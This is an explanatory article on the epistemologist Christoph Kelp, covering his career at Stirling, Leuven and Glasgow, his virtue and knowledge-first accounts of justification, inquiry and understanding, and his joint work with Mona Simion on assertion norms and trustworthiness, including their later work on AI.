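# Christoph Kelp: his career in epistemology and his work on trustworthy AI

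## Who is Christoph Kelp, and how did he come to Glasgow?

Christoph Kelp is Professor of Philosophy at the University of Glasgow and one of the three founders of its COGITO Epistemology Research Centre. He works in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, and has written on what knowledge is, when a belief is justified, what people aim at when they inquire, and what rules govern assertion. Readers from artificial intelligence will usually see his name alongside that of Mona Simion, a philosopher now at Oxford and his most frequent co-author. In 2023 the two published "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", a journal article on what would make an AI system deserve trust, and they are now writing a book on knowledge and AI. The article applies to AI some ideas about functions and obligations that they had developed for human speech and trust. Some of those ideas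 go back to questions Kelp asked in his doctorate.

### Knowledge and luck

Epistemology is about how people should, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, "go about the business of determining what is true". One of its old questions is how knowing something differs from merely being right about it. Someone who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads did not know that it would. For a long time philosophers held that knowledge also requires justification, so a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she has good grounds for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a short paper with two counterexamples, which most philosophers have accepted.

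In an everyday version, a woman glances at a stopped clock in a station hall, sees that it shows ten past four, and believes that it is ten past four. The clock has always been right before, so her belief is justified. It is also true, but only because she happened to look exactly twelve hours after the clock stopped. Most people would say that she does not know what time it is. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified but true only by luck.

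Kelp's doctoral thesis, *A Minimalist Approach to Epistemology* (2007), starts from one of Gettier's own examples. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get the job they both want, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Then Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. The thesis takes up an argument from Edward Craig, Linda Zagzebski and Luciano Floridi that adding a further condition to justified true belief can't rule out all such lucky cases if a belief could meet that condition and still be false.

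Knowledge-first epistemology uses knowledge to explain justified belief and other notions, rather than trying to build knowledge out of them. *"Knowledge First" and Its Limits* (Lossau, 2022) traces the slogan to Timothy Williamson's book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), which proposed treating knowledge as an unanalysable starting point.

Virtue epistemology explains knowledge and justified belief through the believer's abilities. On this approach, the woman in the station hall lacks knowledge because she is right by coincidence rather than through her skill at reading clocks. Virtue epistemologists have often offered their view as the kind of definition of knowledge that Williamson gave up on, so the two approaches do not obviously fit together. Kelp has spent much of his career combining them.

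### Berlin, Stirling, Leuven

Kelp studied philosophy as an undergraduate at the Free University of Berlin and at Leuven in Belgium, and took his master's degree at St Andrews and Stirling, according to *Christoph Kelp*, a Zotero profile he wrote as a young postdoctoral researcher. He then wrote his doctorate at Stirling under Duncan Pritchard, with Alan Millar as second supervisor. A later Glasgow news item dates the PhD to 2010, but this must be a mistake, because the thesis is dated 16 July 2007 and his profile also gives 2007.

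Several of Kelp's later themes appear in his thesis. He borrowed a strategy from the theory of truth, where some philosophers had stopped looking for a definition and instead characterised the concept through a set of platitudes. His platitudes about knowledge were, among others, that nobody knows a falsehood, that people believe what they know, that someone who knows a thing is typically a good informant about it, and that knowledge excludes luck. From the platitude about luck he derived a "safety" condition, roughly that a known belief could not easily have been false. The woman at the station fails this condition because the same glance a minute later would have misled her. But Kelp then found a Gettier case in which the belief is safe and the person still does not know. He concluded that this person does not reach the truth through her cognitive abilities, so he added an ability condition,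 which is the central idea of virtue epistemology.

In the thesis, Kelp also defended the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it, and assertion later became the subject of his first book with Simion. He drew on Craig's proposal that the concept of knowledge serves to flag good informants, and suggested that even if the ability condition failed to solve Gettier's problem, his approach might still yield a functional definition of knowledge. In most of his writing since, he has continued to ask what things are for.

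Kelp returned from Stirling to Leuven for a postdoctoral post on the Formal Epistemology Project, which Igor Douven directed. According to the University of Groningen, the project brought together philosophy, logic, probability theory, psychology, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Its Leuven funding ran from 2007 to 2010, and Douven then moved it to Groningen. Kelp stayed in Leuven, but the two kept publishing together for several years.

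Their paper on disagreement shows what the formal side of this work looked like. Douven and Kelp (2011), in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*, asked what a person should do on finding that an equally well-placed colleague disagrees. Philosophers had mostly studied single cases. Douven and Kelp proposed to judge a response as a policy: what happens to a whole community if its members respond that way again and again? For this they turned to a computer model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which every agent tries to estimate a number τ between 0 and 1. At each step an agent looks at its "neighbours", the agents whose current estimates lie within a distance ε of its own, and revises its estimate by the rule

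new estimate = α × (average of the neighbours' estimates) + (1 − α) × τ

The second term represents evidence, which pulls the agent towards the truth, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to other people instead. If twenty-five agents with ε at 0.1 average opinions without any evidence, they split into separate camps. With α at 0.5 and τ at 0.75, they all converge.

The more interesting results come from a version with noisy evidence, which indicates τ only approximately. Communities whose members listen more to each other (a higher α and a higher ε) then end up closer to the truth on average, but communities whose members keep to their own evidence get moderately close sooner. Douven and Kelp concluded that the right response to a disagreeing peer may depend on whether an investigation needs speed or accuracy. The simulations came from other work, some of it Douven's, and their own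 contribution was the argument that researchers in two literatures had been ignoring each other's work. The models are also crude. In one extension, giving some agents more weight than others made no significant difference, which Douven and Kelp took as a sign that the model was still too simple to capture reputation.

From 2010 to 2013 Kelp held an individual postdoctoral project at Leuven, "The Value of Knowledge", and then a Research Professorship until he left for Scotland. A 2014 job advertisement, ILLC's *Postdoctoral and PhD fellowships in epistemology, Leuven (Belgium)*, lists him as principal investigator of a project on "Knowledge First Virtue Epistemology", funded by the university and the Flemish research foundation FWO until 2017/18. The group he led already had two doctoral students and was recruiting two more people. He later used the project's title as the subtitle of his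 first book, *Good Thinking* (2018).

### Glasgow

Kelp joined Glasgow as a lecturer in May 2017. He said in the university's announcement, *Dr Kelp wins Young Epistemologist prize 2017* (University of Glasgow, 2017), that he started the job the same week he presented the winning paper, "Inquiry and the Transmission of Knowledge", at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The conference programme, *REC 2017* (Rutgers Epistemology Conference), still lists him at KU Leuven, and also lists that year's other winner, Miriam Schoenfield.

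The University of Michigan's *Sarah Moss recipient of 2011 Young Epistemologist Prize* (2011) describes the prize as going to the best epistemology paper by someone who received a PhD within the past ten years. If that rule still held in 2017, Kelp was in his last year of eligibility. Simion won the same prize in 2021.

His promotions are harder to date. An author's note from about 2021 (Alibris, *Christoph Kelp*) lists him as Senior Lecturer, and his current University of Glasgow staff page (*Professor Christoph Kelp*) lists him as Professor. In 2021 he also became the first Executive Director of the British Society for the Theory of Knowledge, a new body for promoting research in epistemology. The announcement on the philosophy news site Daily Nous (*New*, 2021) lists Simion and their Glasgow colleague J. Adam Carter with him on the management committee.

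The same three people had founded COGITO in 2018. Carter was its first director, according to the University of Glasgow's *COGITO launches!* (29 August 2018). Simion took over in 2021 or 2022. Her CV, Academia Europaea's *Mona Simion*, last changed in July 2025, lists her as Deputy Director until 2022 and Director from then on, while the University of Oxford's *Mona Simion* dates her directorship from 2021 to 2025. She moved to Oxford in 2026 and now calls herself Honorary Director on her own website, so it is unclear who directs COGITO today.

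Kelp's staff page lists him as Director of *Cogito*, a centre at the University of Glasgow. The centre's own page, which is undated but was online in August 2026, lists Simion as Director and Carter and Kelp as Deputy Directors. Neither page is reliable evidence of who holds these posts now. The centre's page still gives a Glasgow email address for Simion, months after her move. The staff page's list of publications dates from 10 July 2026, but the biography above it mentions no book later than 2023, although Kelp and Simion published one in 2026. He probably called himself Director before Simion left, in which case he did not get the title by succeeding her.

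More likely, the three have run the centre jointly and use the titles loosely. In his Academia Europaea profile, *J. Adam Carter*, last changed in April 2026, Carter describes himself as Co-Director from 2018 to the present. Simion writes that she co-directed the centre with Kelp and Carter for eight years, and in her CV she uses both "Director" and "Co-Director" for the same period. So Kelp is a founder of COGITO and has helped run it from the start, but it is unclear whether he is now its formal head.

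### Working with Simion

Simion earned her bachelor's degree at Leuven in 2012, her master's there in 2013, and her doctorate at St Andrews in 2016. After short spells in Oslo and Cardiff, she came to Glasgow in 2018, the year COGITO was founded. Her first paper with Kelp, "Commodious Knowledge", has a 2015 identifier but did not appear in an issue of *Synthese* until 2017. They published two more papers in 2016, on the value of knowledge and on the norms of belief, and one in 2017 on criticism and blame. Simion is named on at least 27 of the 88 items on Kelp's publication list, which includes edited volumes and special issues.

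Kelp and Simion have published two books together: *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), on assertion, and *Knowledge and Conceptual Engineering* (2026), on the deliberate revision of concepts. In 2023 they also published two papers on trust, "What Is Trustworthiness?", which is about people, and "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The second was the subject of a symposium in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, with Carter among the critics, and Kelp and Simion published their replies in 2025.

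Kelp's turn to trust coincided with a grant of £254,871 from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for "A Virtue Epistemology of Trust". The project ran from 2020 to 2023, with Carter as principal investigator and Kelp and Simion as co-investigators. According to Simion's *Research Projects*, it aimed to develop a method for working out what it takes to trust well and to explain trustworthiness in terms of virtues. Kelp and Simion also lead "Dimensions of Wellbeing", which the Austrian company Therme Group and the University of Glasgow fund jointly. Since 2026 both have been co-investigators, again under Carter, on a British grant of about £1 million to study the ethics and epistemology of technologies that connect brains with computers.

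The largest new project is Simion's. In June 2026 Exeter College (2026), her Oxford college, announced that the European Research Council had awarded her €2.5 million for "The Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence: A Foundational Framework", or AI-KNOW, which will run for five years from April 2027. Its main question is whether AI systems are only sophisticated instruments or can themselves know and understand things, hold justified beliefs and bear responsibility for them. The project has four parts:

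- how to tell a genuine artificial knower from a mere processor of information;
- what such a system would need in order to know, to understand and to make real assertions;
- when people should trust what AI systems tell them, and what to do when they disagree with one;
- how all this applies in courts, medicine, education and the tracking of disinformation.

One question in the project's entry on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, raises the same problem as the stopped clock. Suppose someone asks an AI system about a medicine and gets the right dose, but the system could easily have given a dangerous one. Does she know the dose, or was she just lucky? A philosopher who thinks that knowledge requires safety will be inclined to say that she was lucky. One who thinks that knowledge depends on abilities will first want to know whose abilities count, hers or the system's.

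Kelp has no announced role in AI-KNOW. Simion names him on the grants for trust, wellbeing and neurotechnology in her list of projects, but for AI-KNOW she lists only herself, as principal investigator, and neither the college nor CORDIS lists him as a member. That could change, since the project has not begun and she promises further details. For now, his part in the work on AI is a book with Simion, *Knowledge and Artificial Intelligence*, for Cambridge University Press. The college included it among her forthcoming publications in June 2026, and Simion says she is still working on it.

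## What do his two main books argue?

In *Good Thinking* (2018), Kelp argues that to be justified, a belief has to come from an ability to know things. In *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding* (2021), he argues that people who want an answer to a question are seeking knowledge. In both books he treats believing as a performance with a goal, which can go well or badly, like a shot in archery.

### Abilities to know

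The comparison with archery comes from Ernest Sosa, the most prominent defender of virtue epistemology. In *Knowledge First Virtue Epistemology*, Kelp (2017) sums up Sosa's approach in three terms. A performance is successful if it reaches its goal, competent if it comes from an ability to reach that goal, and apt if it succeeds because it is competent. Sosa takes truth to be the goal of belief. A belief is therefore justified if it comes from an ability to form true beliefs, and it is knowledge if it is true because of that ability.

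This works well for the stopped clock. If a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye, the shot is competent and hits the target, but its competence is not why it hits. The woman in the station hall was right about the time by a similar accident.

Sosa's definition works less well for an example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A driver in the countryside sees a barn and believes it is a barn. He is right, but nearly everything else in the area that looks like a barn is a painted façade, and he could not tell the difference from the road. Kelp shares the common view that the driver does not know he is looking at a barn. But suppose an archer hits the only target on the range that nobody has sabotaged. That shot is apt, since it hit because of the archer's skill. If belief works like archery, the driver's belief is apt too,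 and Sosa's definition would make it knowledge.

Virtue epistemologists have usually dealt with this problem by adding some form of safety, the condition in Kelp's thesis that a known belief could not easily have been false. By 2017 Kelp thought that safety ruled out too much. In his counterexample, a demon wants Mr Blue to come downstairs, look at the hall clock and believe that it is 8:22. If Mr Blue comes down at any other time, the demon will set the clock to 8:22. Mr Blue comes down at exactly 8:22, so the demon does nothing, and the clock is working normally. Kelp says that Mr Blue knows what time it is, although he could easily have been wrong. Any safety condition strict enough to rule out knowledge in the driver's case will also rule it out in Mr Blue's.

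Kelp's solution is to change the goal. He takes belief to aim at knowledge, so that the abilities that matter are abilities to know. His definitions build on one another:

- A person has an *ability to know* propositions in a range R, relative to conditions C, if and only if she has a way of forming beliefs that, used in C, disposes her to form beliefs that amount to knowledge, for any proposition in R.
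- She *exercises* that ability whenever she has it and forms a belief in that way.
- Her belief is *competent*, and therefore justified, if and only if it comes from an exercise of an ability to know and the proposition she believes lies within R.
- Her belief is *apt*, and therefore knowledge, if and only if it is successful (which for Kelp means that it is knowledge), it is competent, and her situation suits the ability.

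The last condition depends on a distinction between two ways circumstances can spoil a performance. If someone shoves an archer as she releases the arrow, she doesn't shoot in her usual way, so she hasn't exercised her ability. If someone removes the target while the arrow is in the air, she has shot in her usual way and so exercised her ability, but she misses. Kelp calls the conditions that went wrong in the second case situational.

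Suppose the woman in the station had looked at the stopped clock a minute later, so that her belief was false. For Sosa it is still justified, because she used her ability to form true beliefs about the time. Kelp agrees, but on his account it is justified because it is competent. Her way of reading clocks gives her knowledge when the clocks are working, and she used it on a question about the time. Her belief isn't knowledge, because a stopped clock makes the situation unsuitable. He can explain the case of the driver among the fake barns in the same way, whereas Sosa's followers need a second explanation.

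The two views differ on lottery cases. Someone holds one ticket in a million and believes, purely because of the odds, that it will lose. Such beliefs are almost always true, so it is hard to see why a follower of Sosa should call this one unjustified. But as Silva (2020) points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification*, the ticket holder can't know from the odds alone that her ticket is a loser, though she could know it from a newspaper report. If reasoning from the odds never gives her knowledge, it is not an ability to know, and on Kelp's definition her belief is not justified. Kelp had already written a paper called "No Justification for Lottery Losers" (2014), and *Good Thinking* has an appendix on lottery cases. Anyone who thinks a belief this likely to be true must be justified will count this verdict against his view.

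In *How to Be a Reliabilist* (2019), Kelp adds that an ability needs the right kind of history. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he holds that learning or natural selection must have tuned it to some set of conditions. He imagines an archer who shoots only when he sees a sculpture by his favourite artist, and always shoots straight up. The artist's only remaining sculpture stands at a range where hidden helpers steer exactly those arrows into the target. The archer hits the target every time, but he has no ability to hit targets.

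This requirement helps with two old problems about justification. In the first, exposure to radiation gives someone accurate hunches about distant events, and one day she finds herself believing that her house is on fire, with no idea where the belief came from. Nothing tuned this process, so her belief is unjustified, however reliable the process is. In the second, a scientist kidnaps a woman and keeps her brain alive in a vat, feeding it experiences of an ordinary morning. She seems to see a clock and believes that it is 7:45. Almost everything she now believes about her surroundings is false, but she learned to read clocks in the normal way and is still using what she learned, so her belief is justified. Kelp states all this for abilities to form true beliefs, and notes that it is easy to adapt to abilities to know.

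Silva doubts that the woman in the vat still has her abilities. A gymnast who loses a leg can no longer do a backflip, and perhaps someone who loses her eyes and body can no longer learn things by looking. In Kelp's terms, they disagree about whether losing one's body is like the vanishing target or like the shove. Kelp treats it as a change of situation, but that works only if the woman's way of forming beliefs begins inside the brain. Silva prefers to base justification on know-how, since the injured gymnast still knows how to do a backflip.

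Silva also raises a problem about defeat, which occurs when new information takes away a person's justification. Someone sees a red wall in ordinary light and believes it is red. Then an apparently reliable source tells her, wrongly, that red lamps are shining on it. Most people would say that her belief is no longer justified. But it came from an ability to recognise colours, so on Kelp's definition it seems as justified as before. Silva suggests Kelp could reply that a person exercises such an ability only when she has no credible information of this sort. Kelp set defeat aside in *How to Be a Reliabilist* and came back to it after both books.

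### Is the account circular?

Kelp calls his definition of knowledge "blatantly circular", because a belief must be successful to be knowledge and must be knowledge to be successful. He accepts the circularity because he isn't attempting a reductive analysis, which would break knowledge down into parts that a person could understand without already having the idea of knowledge.

He still thinks the definition is informative, and uses a wedding to explain why. An official marries two people only if he conducts the ceremony competently and nothing in the situation, such as an unresolved legal objection, prevents the marriage. This can't define marrying people, because competence here means the ability to marry people. But it is true of weddings and not of archery, where a drunk may hit the target by a fluke. Kelp claims that knowing is like marrying a couple in this respect.

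The charge is less serious for his definition of justified belief. Kelp holds that anyone who knows something believes it justifiably, but he does not define knowledge in terms of justified belief, so he can use knowledge to explain justification without circularity.

Kelp shows that someone can consistently hold that Mr Blue knows the time and that the driver among the fake barns doesn't know he is looking at a barn, which safety conditions make difficult. But he gives no reason to hold this to anyone who doubts it. He says the driver's situation is unsuitable because looking at barns there does not tend to produce knowledge. A reader who thinks that the driver does know can reply that the situation is fine, and Kelp concedes in a footnote that his view permits this. His account also leaves room for Mr Blue to know the time but does not imply that he does.

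### What inquirers are after

In *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding*, Kelp (2021) distinguishes inquiry into specific questions, such as whether Napoleon was French, from inquiry into general phenomena, such as Napoleon's life. He argues that knowledge is the constitutive aim of inquiry into specific questions, and understanding that of inquiry into general phenomena. A constitutive aim makes an activity what it is, as checkmate does for chess.

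Kelp gave his reasons a few years earlier in *Inquiry, knowledge and understanding* (2018), an article that starts from the idea that someone who inquires into a question wants to settle it for herself. She has to settle it properly, which takes more than believing an answer, since committed deniers of climate change have settled that question for themselves too. Philosophers have proposed four standards for settling a question properly: her belief should be true, justified, both true and justified, or knowledge. Kelp uses Gettier cases to choose between them.

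The book includes a case about a diamond mine, which Hu (2023) quotes in full in *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry*. A man considering buying the mine hires a geologist for two weeks to find out whether it still contains diamonds. After a day she has a sample of stones that pass every available test, so she concludes that there are diamonds and flies home. The man then learns from the news that the seller had planted fakes exactly where she was digging, and that no current test can detect them. Unknown to everyone, there are real diamonds in another corner of the mine.

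The geologist's belief is true and justified, yet the buyer can send her back to work without a new contract. Kelp combines this with the general principle that whoever achieves the aim of an activity is released from any commitment to achieve it. The geologist has not been released, so she has not achieved the aim of her inquiry. That aim therefore can't be true belief, justified belief or the two together. The only remaining candidate is knowledge, which she lacks.

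The article adds a case about a reward for the first person to find out whether a man's wife is having an affair with a colleague. The first claimant has evidence that her workmates staged, and names the wrong colleague. The second arrives a little later with a video of her with the right one. Both correctly answer yes on good evidence, but the second should get the money.

Kelp also uses an example about progress in the book. A prison warder has to find out whether any inmate has drugs. He finds white powder under one man's bed, the man confesses, and the warder believes that someone has drugs. This is true, but only because another inmate has some. The warder later discovers that the powder is harmless and the confession false, and he resumes his search. Kelp says the warder has made progress by discovering his mistake and clearing a suspect. But people can't make progress towards an aim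 they have already achieved, so the warder can't have achieved his aim when he formed his first belief, even though it was justified and true.

Hu (2022), reviewing *Inquiry, Knowledge, and Understanding* for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, sums up the thought behind these cases as that the question "has not been properly closed" for such an inquirer, because others can sensibly ask her to do more research. The next year Hu defended veritism, the view that inquiry aims at true belief, against these arguments. He changes the story of the mine so that the geologist's stones are real and the news about fakes is a lie, which the seller spread to keep the mine for himself. Now she knows that there are diamonds, since most philosophers agree that a false report she has never heard does not destroy her knowledge. But the buyer has heard the report and can still ask her to investigate further, so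 by Kelp's principle knowledge would not be the aim of inquiry either. Hu concludes that the principle is false, because the geologist can reach the aim of her own inquiry before she gives the buyer the evidence she owes him, which must be good enough to convince him.

This seems a good reply, and it also fits the case of the reward, where the first claimant's evidence is of no use to the husband by the time he presents it. Kelp's wording also helps his case somewhat. The geologist's job is to "find out" whether there are diamonds, and nobody finds something out without coming to know it. A veritist can say that the contract requires knowledge, while inquiry as such requires only truth.

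Hu is less convincing about the warder. He argues that if the aim were knowledge, the warder would have made no progress, because the warder has gone from a justified true belief to having no good reason to believe anything about it. But in one obvious sense the warder is closer to knowing. Before, he had stopped looking, and now he is searching again with one fewer inmate to check. Hu explains the warder's progress by saying that an inquirer also wants true beliefs about related questions, such as whether her evidence is any good, and that the warder has gained one. This is plausible, but it makes veritism much less simple. Hu ends up saying that the question whether someone has drugs is not, on its own, a proper object of inquiry.

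Kelp's publication list includes no reply to Hu. Another critic, Beddor (2024), comes from the opposite direction. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, he argues that if inquiry aims at knowledge, we must give up the attractive idea that a person can know something without being absolutely certain of it. He keeps that idea and rejects the view that inquiry aims at knowledge, proposing instead that inquirers try to make their degrees of confidence as epistemically valuable as possible. Kelp had argued that certainty is too high a standard because someone can properly believe an answer without being certain of it. His argument leaves open whether a person who knows the answer, but isn't certain of it, might reasonably keep looking.

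### Networks, understanding and value

Kelp thinks that if knowledge is the aim of inquiry, this also shows what knowledge is. In *Knowledge*, the second chapter of the 2021 book, he argues that some activities with constitutive aims call for a "network analysis", in which nobody can properly understand one element without grasping its connections with the others. For example, to explain what it is to marry a couple, we have to mention the ceremony and the official's competence, and to explain those, we have to mention marrying people. The explanation is circular, but someone who follows it all the way learns how weddings work.

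According to Hu, Kelp presents this as an alternative to both the traditional search for a definition and Williamson's knowledge-first project. It departs from his earlier work, which explained justified belief in terms of knowledge, because nothing in a network comes first. Kelp also argues in the chapter that this is a better non-reductive account than Williamson's, on which knowledge is a mental state of its own kind. In 2017 he had preferred to stay neutral about that.

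Kelp had developed his account of understanding separately, in "Understanding Phenomena" (2015). Philosophers of science had mostly held either that understanding something means knowing a correct explanation of it, or that it means being able to manipulate representations of it, such as models. Kelp rejects both views. Against the first, he uses Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies, which shows that weight makes no difference to how fast things fall. If heavier bodies fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would slow it down, yet the two together would be heavier and so should fall faster. Someone who follows the argument understands that acceleration doesn't depend on mass, without knowing what explains it. Against the second, he points out that severely dyslexic people may know a great deal about a subject without being able to manipulate representations of it.

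On his own account, someone understands a phenomenon maximally if their knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and maximally well connected. The closer others come to that ideal, the better they understand it. Whether it is true to say simply that someone "understands" the phenomenon depends on the context, which determines certain tasks. The person must know enough that they would be likely to succeed at those tasks if they also had the necessary skills and favourable conditions. A pupil might understand Napoleon's life well enough for a school exam but not for writing a biography.

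This definition lets Kelp treat the two kinds of inquiry alike, since the first aims at knowledge of one truth and the second at knowledge of a whole connected body of truths. It also accounts for how someone studying Napoleon's life makes progress by learning that he was French, even though that fact explains nothing. But the definition includes no measure of how far a person is from complete knowledge, so it is unclear how much a trivial fact should count.

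Kelp returns to the reward to argue that understanding requires knowledge, not just true belief. This time the husband offers it for the full story of the affair. The first claimant takes his account from an official report that a corrupt agent made up, but by great luck everything in the report is true. Kelp says that this claimant does not understand what happened, and that the money should go to the careful researcher who arrives after him. The case has the same weakness as the earlier ones, since the husband may just not want to pay for a story from a source he knows is bogus.

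Kelp also uses the aim of inquiry to answer a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, which asks why knowledge is better than true belief if a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. He argues that an activity with a constitutive aim has its own domain of value, within which that aim is valuable for its own sake. Since the aim of inquiry is knowledge rather than mere true belief, knowledge is more valuable within inquiry, much as checkmate has value within chess. This doesn't show why anyone should care about inquiring in the first place.

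The last chapter of the book is about scepticism, and Kelp's earlier definitions suggest one way to resist it. A sceptic may say that the woman in the station can't know the time even from a working clock, because she can't prove that she isn't a brain in a vat. On Kelp's definitions, she needs an ability to know the time and a situation that suits it, but she doesn't have to prove that the situation is suitable. This won't satisfy a sceptic who denies that anybody knows anything, because Kelp defines these abilities by the knowledge they produce, and such a sceptic will deny that anyone has them.

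Since then Kelp has returned to defeat in a short book, *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* (2023), and in several papers, the latest of them with Simion and Lilith Mace. In 2026 he and Miloud Belkoniene published a paper on understanding and accumulating risks of error. If someone has a hundred beliefs, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 37%. Many philosophers conclude that she can be justified in believing each one without being justified in believing them all together. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Kelp and Belkoniene argue that no adequate account of understanding is compatible with this limit on justification. The issue matters for Kelp's own account, on which understanding a phenomenon well means knowing many connected truths about it.

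## What did Kelp and Simion work out together before they turned to AI?

Much of Kelp and Simion's joint work starts from the idea that functions give rise to norms. Because hearts are for pumping blood, there is a right way for a heart to beat. Kelp and Simion think something similar holds for human practices, particularly telling people things. Their later theory of trustworthiness is about obligations of every kind.

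### Functions and norms

Nobody designed the heart, so its function can't come from a designer's intentions. On the etiological theory of functions, it comes from the heart's history. Kelp (2020), in *Moral Assertion*, gives three conditions. Things of a certain type have the function of producing an effect in a system if and only if:

- earlier things of that type produced the effect in the system's ancestors;
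- this benefited those ancestors;
- the benefit explains why things of that type still exist in the system.

Our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept our ancestors alive to pass on the genes for hearts. Hearts have always made a thumping noise too, but the noise benefited nobody, so making it is not one of their functions.

To get from functions to norms, Kelp separates three things. A heart *fulfils its function* when it pumps blood. It *functions normally* when it works as hearts did when they acquired that function, which includes beating at a certain rate. *Normal conditions* are the conditions hearts worked in at that time, such as being connected to arteries and veins. If a surgeon disconnects a healthy heart, it may beat at the right rate for a while but pump no blood. It functions normally without fulfilling its function, because its conditions are no longer normal. A diseased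 heart may do the reverse and pump enough blood to keep someone alive despite a badly irregular beat.

On Kelp's account, a heart is good if it is disposed to pump blood when it functions normally in normal conditions, so the disconnected heart is still a good heart. He calls this an evaluative norm. He also recognises a prescriptive norm, on which a heart works as it should when it functions normally. Both norms are biological because staying alive is a biological benefit. A practice that benefits people by giving them knowledge has epistemic norms instead.

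### What is assertion for?

Kelp applied this theory to assertion in *Assertion* (2018), a paper that became the basis for two chapters of Kelp and Simion's *Sharing Knowledge* (2021). He compares conversation to a coffee shop, where baristas make espresso and customers pay for it. Because customers enjoyed earlier cups, they kept buying espresso and the baristas kept making it. The espresso's function is therefore to give customers a pleasant taste. In a conversation, the speaker supplies an assertion, and the hearer's belief takes the place of payment. Hearers have often gained knowledge from assertions, so they go on believing what people tell them, which gives speakers a reason to go on telling them things. Kelp concludes that the function of assertion is to generate knowledge in hearers, and that an assertion is therefore epistemically good if and only if it is disposed to generate such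 knowledge when it functions normally in normal conditions.

The best-known norm of assertion is Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Williamson thinks a practice can be assertion only if this rule governs it. Kelp and Simion reject that claim but keep the rule. They use it to determine when someone may make an assertion, and the function of assertion to determine which assertions are good.

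The two standards can conflict. Suppose a clerk at a station information desk has to read out train times from a new timetable. He believes the timetable is wrong, but it is accurate, and he reads it out faithfully. When he tells a passenger that her train leaves at 4:30, he breaks Williamson's rule, because he doesn't believe what he says and so doesn't know it. But the passenger believes him and plausibly comes to know when her train leaves, as would anyone else who asked. On Kelp and Simion's account, the clerk's assertion seems to be good even though he should not have made it.

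Kelp and Simion also explain why assertion should have such a rule. According to Greco's (2023) review of *Sharing Knowledge*, they think it makes sense to regulate a practice when it matters that its products reliably fulfil their function, when people can make those products in more and less reliable ways, and when those people dislike criticism. Assertion meets all three conditions. Hearers can rarely learn something from a speaker who doesn't know it, so criticising people who assert what they don't know should increase the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge.

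Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, replies that this argument supports many other rules equally well. One is a rule against old news, which says to assert something only if your audience doesn't already know it. Suppose that out of a hundred assertions, seventy give hearers new knowledge, fifteen fail because the speaker lacks knowledge, and fifteen fail because the hearer already has it. If speakers left out either group of failures, the success rate would rise from 70% to about 82%. The rule against old news has a slight advantage, because a hearer occasionally learns something from a speaker who doesn't know it, as the passenger did, but nobody can learn what she already knows. Ichikawa concludes that Kelp and Simion have shown only that the knowledge rule is one of many useful rules. They could answer that misleading someone is worse than boring her,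 which seems true, but their argument relies only on how often assertions succeed, not on how much harm the bad ones do.

Ichikawa also doubts that assertion has only one function. Sweaters keep people warm and make them look good, and both benefits help to explain why sweaters still exist. By Kelp and Simion's general definition, a warm but unflattering sweater is both a good sweater, because it fulfils one function, and not a good sweater, because it fails to fulfil another. Assertions likewise give hearers knowledge and true beliefs, settle questions and build social ties. In a footnote, Kelp and Simion assume that generating knowledge is the only epistemic function of assertion. They could avoid the contradiction by saying that things are good or bad only relative to a function. But then they would have no reason to reject Ruth Millikan and Peter Graham's view that assertion has the function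 of generating true belief.

Kelp himself gives moral assertion a different function, which is to generate understanding. Suppose a woman hears from a reliable friend that the local pub is showing tonight's match. Nobody would object if she passed this on. But if the friend tells her that it is immoral to go to that pub, and she passes this on without knowing why, that seems wrong, even though Kelp thinks she may well know it is true. To explain the difference, he argues that hearers don't usually accept a bare moral claim, but may accept it from someone who adds that the pub makes small children wash the dishes. People would eventually stop making moral claims if nobody believed them, so moral assertion continues because it helps people understand why things are wrong. On his view, people ought to make moral assertions only if they have that understanding themselves.

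This explanation is neat, but it depends on how people respond to moral claims, and Kelp's evidence for that is how he would expect hearers, including himself, to respond. If many communities have passed on their moral rules without explaining them, moral assertion might have a less demanding function on his own theory.

Greco argues that Kelp and Simion's own reasoning should lead them to say that the function of assertion is to transmit knowledge, not to generate it. They accept that hearers usually learn things the speaker already knows, and that an assertion rarely generates knowledge the speaker lacks. The disagreement may be mostly about words, since Kelp and Simion seem to count any assertion that gives a hearer knowledge as generating it in her.

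Greco's other objection concerns speakers' intentions. Speakers usually mean to do something by asserting, such as giving a hearer a reason to believe what they say. If achieving what its speaker intended makes an assertion epistemically better, then its etiological function explains only part of what makes it good. Greco thinks that if Kelp and Simion revised the book's view to meet both objections, they could keep much of it, including its defence of the knowledge rule.

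### What makes a person trustworthy?

Most philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance, which is just counting on something to happen. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Carter and Simion illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Someone who relies on a shelf to hold a vase may be disappointed if the shelf gives way, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed. She might well feel betrayed if a friend had promised to look after the vase and then forgot.

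Annette Baier, whose work from the 1980s shaped much of this debate, thought the difference lies in goodwill. On her view, a person who counts on a selfish colleague to act selfishly relies on him but doesn't trust him. People who trust someone count on her goodwill towards them, and she is trustworthy if that goodwill is why she reliably keeps her commitments. One difficulty is that people often trust others without knowing much about their motives, as the philosopher Simon Blackburn observed.

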